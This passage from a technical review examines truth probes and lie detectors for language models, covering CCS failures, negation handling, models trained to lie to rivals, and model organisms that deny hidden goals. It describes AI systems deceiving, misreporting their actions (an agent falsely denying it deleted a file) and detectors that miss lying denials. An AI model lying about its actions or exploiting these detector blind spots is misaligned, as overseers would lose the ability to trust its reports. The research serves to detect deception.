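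The theorems also do not establish which probe training will find. A linear probe can use a feature only if the activations contain a signal for it that reverses between "Yes" and "No", and a model is unlikely to have such a signal for the number of letters. Only experiments can settle whether it has one for more troublesome features.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues trained probes on film reviews using Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to about 50%. Many of the probes instead identified the added word perfectly. Two other unsupervised methods failed in the same way.

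Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain how the added word can mislead a probe even though both texts in a pair end with the same word, which should cancel out. Let d be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". If the model represents the combination of the added word and the answer, a, its activations contain a signal for a × d. Like the signal for truth, this signal reverses within each pair and averages zero within each group.

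In a more realistic experiment, the prompt included "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the final answer, rather than finding a representation of her beliefs.

In a third experiment, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion of the text. It described her as an anti-capitalist who gives the wrong topic whenever a text is about a company. For new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer that Alice would give. This result is less certain, because the other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer, and Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce it with three other models.

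### How much work does the norm do?

The consistency loss may contribute little to CCS's performance in practice. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each part of the CCS loss in turn, using Llama-2-7B and five datasets on which CCS worked well.

| Loss | Average accuracy across the five datasets |
|---|---|
| Both terms | 87–100% |
| Confidence only | 81–100% |
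| Consistency only | 60–70% |

The consistency loss does badly alone because a probe can satisfy it with a direction along which the activations hardly vary. Every output is then close to 0.5, so each pair adds up to about 1. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions with high variation, which often track truth in these datasets. Fry and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different loss, which gave an average accuracy of 75.6%, compared with 71.1% for CCS, although they used labelled data to tune it. They credit the success of CCS to its pairs, which isolate how an activation changes when only the answer changes.

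These results don't refute the norm, since the pairs are built on the assumption that one answer must be true and the other false. But they mean that a CCS probe's success is weak evidence that logical consistency enabled it to identify the true answers.

### Attempts at repair

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distracting features before training. They averaged the two activations in each pair, which cancels whatever reverses between the answers, including truth, and leaves features that the two texts share, such as the added word. They then grouped the pairs by these averages and normalised each group separately. Within the "Banana" group d is constant, so a × d is just a, and normalisation removes it. With random words added, this raised the accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 53% to 77%. A supervised probe reached 94%, so the information was present in the activations.

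Schouten and Bloem replaced the loss with a calculation that needs no random starting point. It returns a ranked list of directions along which the two activations in a pair nearly cancel when added, relative to how much they vary separately. The list can reveal that the pairs differ in more than truth. In one dataset, the task is to choose which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of another. The top direction separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones, and the second predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy. Someone without labels would still have to work out which direction to trust.

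They also applied the method to city sentences in all four versions of each fact. The first direction (t_G in the earlier equation) separated true from false sentences, the second (t_P) showed whether the core claim held, and the third (b) separated affirmative from negated sentences. The method ranks perpendicular vectors by length, so if these three are perpendicular, t_G was longer than t_P at layer 16, the layer they used. Bao and colleagues had found that probes trained on affirmative sentences failed at layer 12 of the same model, so t_G may become longer than t_P somewhere between layers 12 and 16.

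Neither repair is a general solution. Canavan and colleagues tested several unsupervised methods on political statements. The prompt asked either whether a statement was factually correct or which political side it took, but most methods found the political side in both cases. Combining several probes or adding labelled examples from an easier task helped only partly.

### Whose belief is it?

A probe can satisfy the norm by finding a representation of someone else's beliefs instead of the model's own. A committed flat-earther accepts "The Earth is flat" and rejects "The Earth is not flat", so a representation of that person's beliefs satisfies the norm as well as a representation of the truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect capable models to have many such representations, because predicting what people write is easier with a record of what different groups believe. These representations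 would also pass further tests of consistency, such as whether a probe handles "and" correctly. Burns has suggested that there may be few enough of them for researchers to list them all and pick out the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, since a model could represent the views of every culture, political group and famous person in its training data.

The other standards can narrow the choice. Accuracy rules out the flat-earther's beliefs, but not those of someone who is right about everything we can check and wrong about the rest. Testing whether the model uses the representation can help in that case, as long as researchers test it in many settings, because a model also uses its representation of Alice's beliefs when it writes as Alice. Consistency under negation is good evidence that a representation is a belief, and a representation that lacks it on most pairs is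 a poor candidate. But consistency alone can't identify a model's beliefs, because a representation can be consistent whether it tracks the truth, someone else's opinion or a word at the end of the prompt.

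## When a model judges a negated statement wrongly, does it still represent the truth?

A language model may call "Paris is not in Australia" false for one of three reasons. Its activations may not represent whether the sentence is true. They may represent this, but the answer may depend on something else, such as whether Paris and Australia usually appear together. Or the model may use its representation of the truth to give a wrong answer on purpose.

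Different evidence would support each explanation. If the model doesn't represent the truth, no probe should find it at any layer, unless the probe can work it out from other information. If the model represents the truth but doesn't use it, a probe will correctly classify statements that the model judges wrongly. The fault is then in the readout, the step that turns what the activations represent into an answer, and researchers should be able to correct the answers by changing only that step. The shortcut heads that favour "frog" after "not an amphibian" could cause such a fault. If the model is deliberately misreporting, it should answer truthfully when it has no reason to mislead and reliably reverse the truth when it does.

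### The first comparisons of probes and answers

By 2023, several groups had found probes that were more accurate than the model's own answers, and some researchers took this as a sign that models lie. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined disagreements between probes and answers in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. The probes were always more accurate, but the margin varied. For GPT-J, the probe scored 62.5% and the model's answers 61.8% on one set, compared with 71.0% and 50.4% on another.

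Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements by confidence. In "confabulation", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. In "heterogeneity", the probe and the model do better on different questions. They reserved "deception" for cases where the probe is confidently right and the model is confidently wrong, but the term does not imply that the model intended to deceive. Such cases were frequent in only one of the three sets, where the probe also made many errors. Combining the probe's and the model's predictions beat the probe alone in four of six comparisons, so the model's answers contained some information that the probe had missed.

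The comparison also favoured the probes because they were trained on many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, it did better than the original model's probe on two of the three datasets.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared how well probes and output probabilities rank correct answers above incorrect ones. On average across three models, the probes did 40% better in relative terms. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. These results concern ordinary factual questions, but they make it plausible that a model can represent more than it expresses.

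### A wrong threshold or a wrong order

A model can answer badly even if it ranks true statements above false ones. Suppose a statement's score is the logarithm of the odds of "True" over "False", and the model answers "True" when the score is above zero. If two true statements score −1 and −2 and two false ones score −3 and −4, the model answers "False" four times. Its ranking is still perfect, and moving the threshold from zero to −2.5 would make every answer right. If the true statements instead score −3 and −4 and the false ones −1 and −2, the model still answers "False" four times, but no threshold would make more than half of the answers right.

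*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested whether Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, could tell if 1,200 conclusions followed from lists of premises. Half did, and most of the others were valid conclusions with a negation added or removed. The model answered "yes" every time. Yet the scores behind its answers largely separated valid conclusions from invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.887, and a probe reached 0.964. Applying a single new threshold to the answer scores raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and including four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the answer scores. The paper concludes that most "hidden knowledge" is already present in the output scores.

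Laubrock objects that a bad threshold can't explain scores that are in the wrong order. To measure the order separately, he uses d′ ("d-prime"), which comes from psychologists' work on how well observers detect a signal:

d′ = √2 · z(AUROC)

The function z converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. An AUROC of 0.5 gives a d′ of 0, 0.76 gives 1, and 0.24 gives −1. If the scores of true and false statements are normally distributed with equal spread, d′ is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. Moving the threshold doesn't change d′. A negative d′ means the model tends to give false statements higher scores than true ones. An AUROC of 1 would give an infinite d′, so Laubrock caps his values, here at 4.54.

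Reversed rankings occur in other experiments too. When Villuri and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to answer "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" otherwise, its AUROC fell to 0.03 with one order of the options. Jang and colleagues asked models whether a proposed answer was correct and varied the word for "correct". Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.754 when "0" meant correct and 0.479 when "No" did. The model evidently had information about which answers were right, but lost it when it had to use a negative word to mean "correct".

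### Six models before and after post-training

Laubrock asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether each of the negated city statements was true or false. He also trained probes on the activation at the last token of the prompt, two-thirds of the way through the network. The table gives d′ for the answers and the probes, starting with the model whose base version answered worst. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning.

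| Model | Answers, base | Answers, after SFT | Answers, final | Probe, base | Probe, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | – | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.34 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | – | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 | 4.54 | 4.31 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | – | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

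The Gemma base models are hard to interpret because they gave "True" and "False" a combined probability of only about a quarter or less. The clearest cases are the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, which judged the affirmative city statements almost perfectly, with a d′ of at least 4.38, so they had the geography right. If they had ignored "not", they would have scored about −4.4 on the negated statements. Their scores of 0.80 and −0.88 suggest that "not" had a large effect on their answers, but not large enough to reliably rank true negated statements above false ones.

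Both base models also answered "False" to nearly every negated statement, so their thresholds were wrong too. But even the best threshold would have helped little. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, it would give OLMo 2 an accuracy of about 66% and leave Apertus at chance. Fine-tuning must therefore have improved how well the scores rank true statements above false ones.

Post-training made much less difference on affirmative statements about a wider range of facts. OLMo 2's answers on these statements already had a d′ of 1.79 before post-training, close to the probe's 2.15. Many of the remaining errors probably fit the first of the three explanations, that the model had never learned the facts.

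Laubrock also trained probes on the affirmative city statements and applied them to the negated ones. In the base models, these probes tended to score false negated statements higher than true ones, with a d′ of −1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus. After supervised fine-tuning, new probes trained in the same way tended to score the true ones higher, with a d′ of +0.69 for OLMo 2 and +3.05 for Apertus. The base models' probes had evidently learned whether the city and country match. The base models' answers may have followed the same information, but Laubrock did not check whether they did so on individual statements.

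In terms of the earlier equation, the core-match direction t_P was probably longer than the general truth direction t_G before fine-tuning and shorter afterwards. Earlier experiments had found the same reversal between layers and between models of different sizes, but here only the training changed. This supports Bao and colleagues' suspicion that failed transfer can depend more on the model than on the type of probe. It also means that fine-tuning changed what the activations at the answer position represent, even though the probes trained on negated statements had scored at their maximum all along.

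*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found less change. In Llama-3.1-8B, the truth directions of the base, fine-tuned and final versions were very similar. Copying activations from base models into post-trained ones almost always worked, including on negated city statements, but copying in the opposite direction often failed. The prompts contained four labelled examples, which may have shown the base models how to do the task, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict.

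The fine-tuning data may explain the repair. Laubrock found 2,685 requests in OLMo 2's data to judge statements as true or false, and estimated that Apertus's data contain about 2,300. He didn't test whether these examples caused the repair, but he ran a similar experiment on another judgement, whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Adding about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a small fine-tuning set raised OLMo 2's d′ on unseen news texts from −0.30 to 4.28. On chat messages, where different features distinguish AI writing, d′ fell from 0.04 to −0.58. A small amount of training can therefore improve or worsen how a model reads out a judgement.

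### Swapping layers and activations

The base and fine-tuned versions of a model have the same design and start from the same weights, so Laubrock could combine them. He took the lower layers from one version and the upper layers from the other, a method called model stitching. Both OLMo 2 and Apertus have 32 layers. With the first 8 layers from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one, OLMo 2 had a d′ of 3.76 on 300 pairs, so the repair was intact. With the first 16 from the base model, it fell to 0.38. For Apertus, the figures were 4.15 and −0.94. The weights responsible for the repair are therefore mainly in layers 9–16, well before the model produces its answer. (The first OLMo 2 combination did even better than the fine-tuned model's own 3.20, so a stitched model can behave differently from both of its parents.)

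To find out which part of the prompt mattered, Laubrock ran the fine-tuned model, saved its activations after one layer, and copied them into the base model at selected tokens. He expressed the effect as a share of the difference in d′ between the two versions. These are the results for OLMo 2:

| Layer | Copying the statement's activations | Copying the activations after the statement |
|---|---|---|
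| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% |
| 14 | 67% | 52% |
| 16 | 33% | 97% |

Giving the base model the fine-tuned model's layer-12 activations for the statement alone was enough to recover most of the improvement from fine-tuning. The base model's later layers could evidently produce correct answers when they received better activations, so OLMo 2's errors came largely from how the base model represented the statement and were not purely a readout failure.

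In the original prompt, the question came before the statement and might have changed how the model processed it. Laubrock therefore repeated the experiment with the statement first. The fine-tuned model's activations on the statement still transferred 75% of the repair at layer 12, so fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 represents negated statements in general.

Apertus fits the readout explanation better. Copying the statement's activations transferred at most 23% of the repair, while copying the activations after the statement transferred 96% at layer 10. In the two Gemma models, the activations after the statement also carried the repair from about the middle of the network onwards. Results varied in earlier layers; at layer 16 of Gemma 3 12B, the activations for the instruction and question before the statement carried 90% of the repair.

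These experiments show where the versions differ at a given layer, which may not be where the model computes the truth. The tokens after the statement have already gathered information from it in earlier layers, so copying their activations copies that information too. Replacing the statement's activations at every layer up to a certain depth would help to distinguish where the truth is computed from where the versions differ, but Laubrock did not try this.

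Laubrock did try adding a truth direction to the activations, as Marks and Tegmark had. Moving the last token's activation towards "true" made both fine-tuned models more likely to answer "True". In the base models, the effect was no larger than for control directions. He treats this result only as a consistency check, because a direction that separates true from false at the last token is already closely tied to the answer.

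### Did the probe do the combining?

The probes' perfect scores on the base models can't establish that even these models had combined "not" with the core claim, although Laubrock interprets them that way. He trained and tested the probes only on negated statements, each of which is true exactly when its core claim is false. A probe could therefore learn from the labels to detect whether the city is in the country and reverse the result, which would give a perfect score even if the model had ignored every "not".

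Training one linear probe on affirmative and negated statements together would be a stricter test. Suppose the activations contained only the truth of the core claim, c, and the sentence's polarity, p, each +1 or −1. The probe would then score a sentence as αc + βp. True affirmatives would score α + β and true negated sentences −α − β, while false affirmatives would score −α + β and false negated sentences α − β. Each pair averages zero, so no threshold can put both true types above both false ones. A linear probe that succeeds must therefore use a combination of c and p that the model has already computed. Probes have passed this test in several other models, but Laubrock didn't report it for the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus.

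We don't know whether the Apertus base model computed the truth of negated statements but failed to use it, or only represented the core claim and the "not" separately. The copying experiments can't settle this, because fine-tuning might have taught the model to combine the two for the first time at the tokens after the statement. The reversed transfer probes make separate representation more likely than the perfect scores suggest, although a model can contain a usable general truth direction (t_G) alongside a longer polarity-sensitive one (t_P).

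Even a probe that passed the stricter test wouldn't show that the model uses the truth. The combination of c and p is an exclusive or (XOR), since a sentence is false when either its core claim is false or it contains "not", but not both. The post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* considers the possibility that models represent many such combinations as by-products of other computations. A truth direction could be one of these by-products. To find out, researchers need to change it and see whether the model's answers change.

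Probes can also succeed by using easier cues than the one they are meant to find. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, which made it impossible to tell whether a conclusion followed, a probe still reached an AUROC of 0.817 overall and 0.933 on invalid conclusions made by adding a negation. Much of its success on the full task may therefore have come from how plausible a conclusion sounded. Another useful control is to probe a different model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) reports that probes on an outside model's activations were about as good at predicting whether a model would solve a mathematical problem as probes on that model's own activations, so a probe can succeed there without using knowledge that only the model itself has.

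### When a model misreports on purpose

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained Gemma-2-9B on a game in which a user asked for a secret, 0 or 1, contained in the prompt. The user claimed to be either an ally or a rival, and training rewarded the model for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite. Across three training runs, the model answered rivals falsely every time and almost always told allies the truth.

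A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the secret in conversations with rivals, but a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. The low score therefore doesn't mean that the model had lost or hidden the truth. The secret and the rewarded answer are the same with allies but opposites with rivals, so a probe trained only on allies can't learn which one to track. Jayabahu compares this to training a truth probe only on affirmative statements, where truth and the core claim always agree.

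False answers here depend on both the secret and the listener, which is the evidence needed to show that a misreport is deliberate. The error rate alone would not have been enough, because two other models trained on the game answered rivals falsely about half the time but gave them the same answer whatever the secret was.

The probe's success still doesn't show how the model used the secret, because the prompt stated the secret and the probe may have read a retained copy. When Jayabahu added the more accurate probe's direction to the reward-trained Gemma's activations, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. In a version that had only instructions to deceive rivals, this direction changed the rate of truthful answers much less than the inverted probe's direction. A direction can therefore be good for reading the truth but poor for controlling the answer.

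There is no comparable evidence that the Apertus base model misreported negated statements on purpose. It judged affirmative statements correctly, the prompt gave it no reason to mislead, and its scores were reversed only where a strong association between city and country would reverse them. Laubrock did not vary the model's incentives, so his experiment can't rule out deliberate misreporting, but poor handling of "not" is enough to explain the results.

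## What does negation do to lie detectors?

Many of the lies we most want to catch are denials. An AI agent that has deleted someone's file might report "I did not delete the file". Agents that have done nothing wrong write the same sentence, probably far more often. A lie detector therefore has to tell honest denials from dishonest ones, as well as true affirmative reports from false ones.

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 reports. Half are affirmative, such as "I ran the tests", and half are denials, such as "I did not delete the file". Each half contains ten lies. Among the affirmative reports, a detector flags 95% of the lies and 1% of the honest reports, so on average it catches 9.5 lies and raises 4.9 false alarms. These rates are reversed for denials, because the detector tracks the core claim, "I deleted the file", and not its negation. It usually passes the denial when the agent did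 delete the file and flags it when the agent didn't. It therefore flags 1% of the ten dishonest denials and 95% of the 490 honest ones, which adds an average of 0.1 caught lies and 465.5 false alarms.

The detector could also behave in other ways on denials, with the same performance on affirmative reports:

| Behaviour on denials | Lies caught, of 20 | False alarms | Share of flags that are lies |
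|---|---|---|---|
| Same as on affirmative reports | 19.0 | 9.8 | 66% |
| Inverted | 9.6 | 470.4 | 2% |
| Chance (flags 1% of lies and 1% of honest denials) | 9.6 | 9.8 | 49% |
| Flags every denial | 19.5 | 494.9 | 4% |
| Flags no denial | 9.5 | 4.9 | 66% |

With inversion, 2% of the flagged reports are lies, the same share as among all the reports, so an investigator would do equally well by picking 480 reports at random. Raising the threshold doesn't help. If honest denials score as high as affirmative lies, a threshold that leaves only about ten false alarms flags 2% of the honest denials, and so only about 2% of the affirmative lies.

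The failure of the detector that never flags a denial is the hardest to notice. Two-thirds of its flags are correct, the same share as for the detector that works on both kinds of report, so a team that investigates only flagged reports would see no sign that it was missing every lying denial.

### Probes for truth and probes for intent

The inverted detector in this example is a truth probe. Other probes learn to recognise an intention to deceive. An ideal truth probe would flag a false sentence in a short story and pass a true sentence meant to mislead, while an ideal intent probe would do the opposite.

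*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied a common design for intent probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had introduced a year earlier. The researchers write a fact, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", as the model's response. They run it once after a prompt telling the model to pretend to be an honest person, and once after a prompt telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. They leave out the activations at the last five tokens, so the probe might get the activations for "The blue whale is the" but not for the "largest" or "smallest" that follows. They then train the probe to tell which prompt came before the fact.

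A truth probe trained on affirmative sentences can learn to track the core claim. The intent probe's training data instead pair every response with both prompts, so the response's truth, core claim and polarity are the same in both classes, and the probe cannot use them to separate the classes. A truth probe's failure on negation therefore need not carry over to an intent probe.

A probe could still learn a related shortcut. A model playing a deceptive person may already predict a false ending, such as "smallest", when it reaches "The blue whale is the", and the probe could learn to detect that prediction. But a liar who has begun "The blue whale is not the" needs the ending "largest". Let d be +1 for the deceptive prompt and −1 for the honest one, and let p be the polarity as before. Then −d × p is +1 if the predicted ending makes the core claim true and −1 if it makes it false. If all the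 training sentences are affirmative, p is always +1, so d × p equals d and the probe could learn either signal. A probe that had learned d × p would give inverted results on denials. Training on affirmative and negated responses under both prompts would remove this shortcut.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, facts, layers and token choices. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. They take this as evidence that the probes detect intent rather than content. The result is reasonable evidence that the topic of the training facts matters little. But each score covered a whole dataset, so if all the probes were weak on denials, that weakness would not have appeared as variation.

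Intent probes can also invert for reasons other than negation. With the default prompts, the probe had an AUROC of 0.374 on questions from the MASK benchmark whose answers the model knew, so it tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Prompts about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC to 0.697, but the researchers chose them after seeing the results on that dataset. Across ten datasets, the default probe averaged 0.689. Probes trained directly on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of them, so the activations contained information that the default probe missed.

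### Models told to lie about negated statements

A model may also lie less reliably about negated statements. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked seven models to judge statements as true or false. A neutral prompt simply asked for a judgement, while a deceptive one told the model to be dishonest and "assess the following statement incorrectly". The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the facts. (The paper's caption is ambiguous, and this reading assumes that it compares answers with the facts under both prompts.)

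| Model | Neutral, affirmative | Neutral, negated | Deceptive, affirmative | Deceptive, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97 | 94 | 10 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98 | 98 | 60 | 69 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 96 | 91 | 49 | 57 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98 | 96 | 16 | 44 |
| Mistral 7B | 96 | 91 | 92 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97 | 94 | 79 | 86 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 94 | 90 | 60 | 69 |

When told to lie, every model except Mistral gave more correct answers about negated statements than about affirmative ones. To give a false answer about a negated statement, a model has to apply the "not" and then reverse the result, which is one more reversal than an affirmative statement requires. Llama 3.1 8B handled "not" well under the neutral prompt, so its difficulty probably came from combining "not" with the instruction to lie.

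This affects how researchers should label lies. If they count every answer under the deceptive prompt as a lie, 32% of Llama 3.1 8B's supposed lies about negated statements are true answers, compared with 10% for affirmative statements. This mislabeling alone would make a detector that flagged every false answer and no true one seem to catch 90% of the lies about affirmative statements but only 68% of those about negated ones.

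Long and colleagues also trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to predict the answer the prompt called for. The probes worked under both prompts, and their accuracy peaked around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. On other kinds of statement, including two facts joined by "and" or "or", the TTPD method reached 79% accuracy at layer 16 of Llama under the deceptive prompt, compared with 71% for ordinary logistic regression. These results combine affirmative and negated statements.

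The paper concludes that the model keeps its information about the facts while it lies and changes its choice of word in later layers. But the deceptive prompt always requires the opposite of the true answer, so a probe that predicts this answer could be detecting the truth and reversing it, or detecting the reply that the model has already prepared. Neither signal alone is enough to detect a lie, because an answer is false when a × t = −1, where *a* is +1 for the answer "True" and −1 for "False". Since t = c × p, a detector has to combine the core claim, the polarity and the answer, which a linear probe can do only if the model has already computed the combination.

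A detector could instead detect the instruction to lie. Long and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Llama, the features under deceptive and truthful prompts differed most in layers 10–16. Some were almost always active under one prompt and inactive under the other. A detector built on such features might be unaffected by polarity, but it would also flag the true answers that a model gives when it fails to follow the instruction. Llama 3.1 8B gave such answers three times as often for negated statements, so the detector would still raise more false alarms on those statements.

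### A probe with a polarity direction

In 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from open models in several settings. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested whether probes trained on one kind of lie could detect others. They trained the probes on 1,000 examples from a separate dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four settings from Liars' Bench. One probe, Truth2D, follows Bürger and colleagues by reducing each activation to a truth score and a polarity score.

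The table gives AUROCs for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at layers 20% and 66% of the way through the network, in that order. The probes in the last column were trained on examples from the setting itself and use the activation after a follow-up question.

| What the model lies about | Logistic regression | Truth2D | Trained on the same setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its identity, for example whether it is human | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.73, 0.80 | 1.00, 1.00 |
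| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40, 0.56 | 0.41, 0.61 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| The answer to a multiple-choice question about a hazard | 0.64, 0.31 | 0.64, 0.32 | 0.75, 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.14, 0.15 | 0.94, 0.95 |

In the last setting, the model lies by denying knowledge, and both general probes are strongly inverted. Negation doesn't obviously explain this. Lies about the user's gender are also denials, but the probes are much closer to chance on them. In the multiple-choice questions, the model lies by choosing a wrong option and denies nothing, but the probes are still inverted at the deeper layer.

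Moustafa and colleagues suggest that lying about dangerous knowledge looks different inside the model from ordinary fabrication, and that the mismatch between training and test data contributed to the result. Polarity could also play a part. If the honest answers in the last setting mostly admit the knowledge, they are mostly affirmations, while the lies are denials. A detector that scored every denial as more honest than every affirmation would then have an AUROC near 0, whether or not it could recognise a lie. To separate these explanations, researchers would need honest denials and false claims of knowledge on the same subjects.

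Truth2D's average AUROC for this model was 0.48, almost the same as logistic regression's 0.47. But in Bürger and colleagues' own scenarios, the truth-and-polarity method was much more accurate than logistic regression. The two results are compatible because separating truth from polarity can't fix a probe that has inverted for some other reason.

### Models trained to lie

A model that lies because of its training may differ from one that lies because a prompt tells it to. *Did you lie?*, published in June 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute, compares the two. To study prompted lies, the researchers tested 31 open models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, on trivia questions that each model could answer correctly. To study lies that come from training, they built 13 model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a particular fault. Each had a hidden behaviour,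 such as inventing citations, and denied it when asked.

The researchers tested three detectors that use activations or output probabilities. The Apollo probe is an intent probe of the kind that Natarajan and colleagues studied. The Did-You-Lie probe uses the activation at the model's reply when it is asked whether it lied. The third detector uses the pattern of probabilities in the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, asked after the suspected lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5. The values are medians.

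| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A fourth detector, a language model that read the suspect's written reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained liars. This score is partly an artefact, because the researchers kept only lies where the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

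The first two probes ranked the trained models' answers equally well, but Apollo's balanced accuracy was much lower, so its threshold was poorly placed for these answers. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. Did-You-Lie came close to this, while Apollo was little better than guessing. The researchers had set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of ordinary answers to unrelated requests. In general, a detector's results are sensitive to how its threshold is set. When the researchers corrected how the original Apollo study had set its threshold, the share of lies caught in one role-play test fell from 96% to 73%.

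The two tests also differ in polarity. The prompted lies were wrong answers to trivia questions, while the trained models' lies were denials, such as a claim to have no information about the user's gender. The main comparison therefore doesn't show whether the detectors did poorly because of the models' training or because the lies were denials.

In another experiment, the researchers prompted an ordinary model to keep the user's gender secret, without any training. Apollo's balanced accuracy was still 0.5, with an AUROC of 0.68, while Did-You-Lie reached 0.85. This kind of lie was therefore enough to make Apollo fail, even without training. The same pattern would appear if Apollo's scores shifted for all denials, and might appear if they shifted for any statement a model makes about its own knowledge. False claims to know the user's gender would help distinguish these explanations, but the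 experiment didn't include any.

All the detectors tended to be more accurate on prompted lies in more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. This trend comes only from the trivia questions, so it doesn't show that detectors handle denials better in more capable models.

### When the reply to "Did you lie?" is "No"

An honest model and a model that denies having lied both answer "No" to "Did you lie?", so a probe has to tell them apart by their activations. To train the Did-You-Lie probe, the researchers told models to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. They discarded cases in which an honest model falsely confessed, so every "Yes" in the training data came from a model that had lied, while a "No" could come from either kind.

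They also trained separate probes on two other questions, "Were you being honest with that response?" and "Was the answer you just gave truthful?" A liar who keeps lying has to answer "Yes" to these. Median balanced accuracy on the prompted lies was 0.79 for both, compared with 0.82 for "Did you lie?", and which question worked best varied between models. A probe can therefore be trained on either form of question. But each probe was tested only on the question it was trained on, so the comparison doesn't show whether a probe still works when the question's polarity changes. Jang and colleagues tested this by changing "correct" to "incorrect", and their probe lost much of its accuracy.

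Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on a much larger dataset of 163,016 conversations. About three-quarters end with a follow-up question, and many of these conversations come in four versions:

| First answer | Reply to "Did you answer accurately?" | Is the reply true? |
|---|---|---|
| honest | Yes | yes |
| honest | No | no |
| deceptive | No | yes |
| deceptive | Yes | no |

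In a four-cell design for follow-up questions with four equally common versions, neither the first answer nor the word "Yes" or "No" alone predicts whether the reply is true, so a probe has to combine them.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also reduce the problem of thresholds by writing both a lying and a truthful reply for the model. They score each conversation by subtracting the truthful reply's deception score from the lying reply's. Anything that raises both scores equally, such as an earlier denial in the conversation, cancels out. If the probe adds the same amount to the score of every "No", all the differences change equally and their order stays the same. The method doesn't correct an inverted probe, because reversing both scores also reverses the difference.

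### Honest and lying denials of the same goal

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested these probes on eight model organisms, seven of them from the AI Security Institute. They asked each model about its own hidden goal and about goals it didn't have. Its denials were lies when the goal was its own and honest otherwise. This kept polarity constant, so a detector that responded only to denial would have had an AUROC of about 0.5.

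The main probe had a median AUROC of 0.91. An ensemble of linear probes reached 0.90, so the improvement over the institute's results of June 2026 probably comes more from the training data or the scoring than from using a more complicated probe. A much simpler measure, the model's relative probability of "No" and "Yes" after "Did you respond truthfully?", also had a median of 0.91. As with some models' answers about negated statements, the probabilities were more informative than the word the model would write.

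These results are evidence that a detector can separate lying denials from honest ones, but it would miss many lies in practice. With the threshold set to allow at most 2% false alarms, the main probe caught a median of 40% of the lies. If all 1,000 reports in the opening example were denials, the probe would catch about 8 of the 20 lies and raise up to 20 false alarms.

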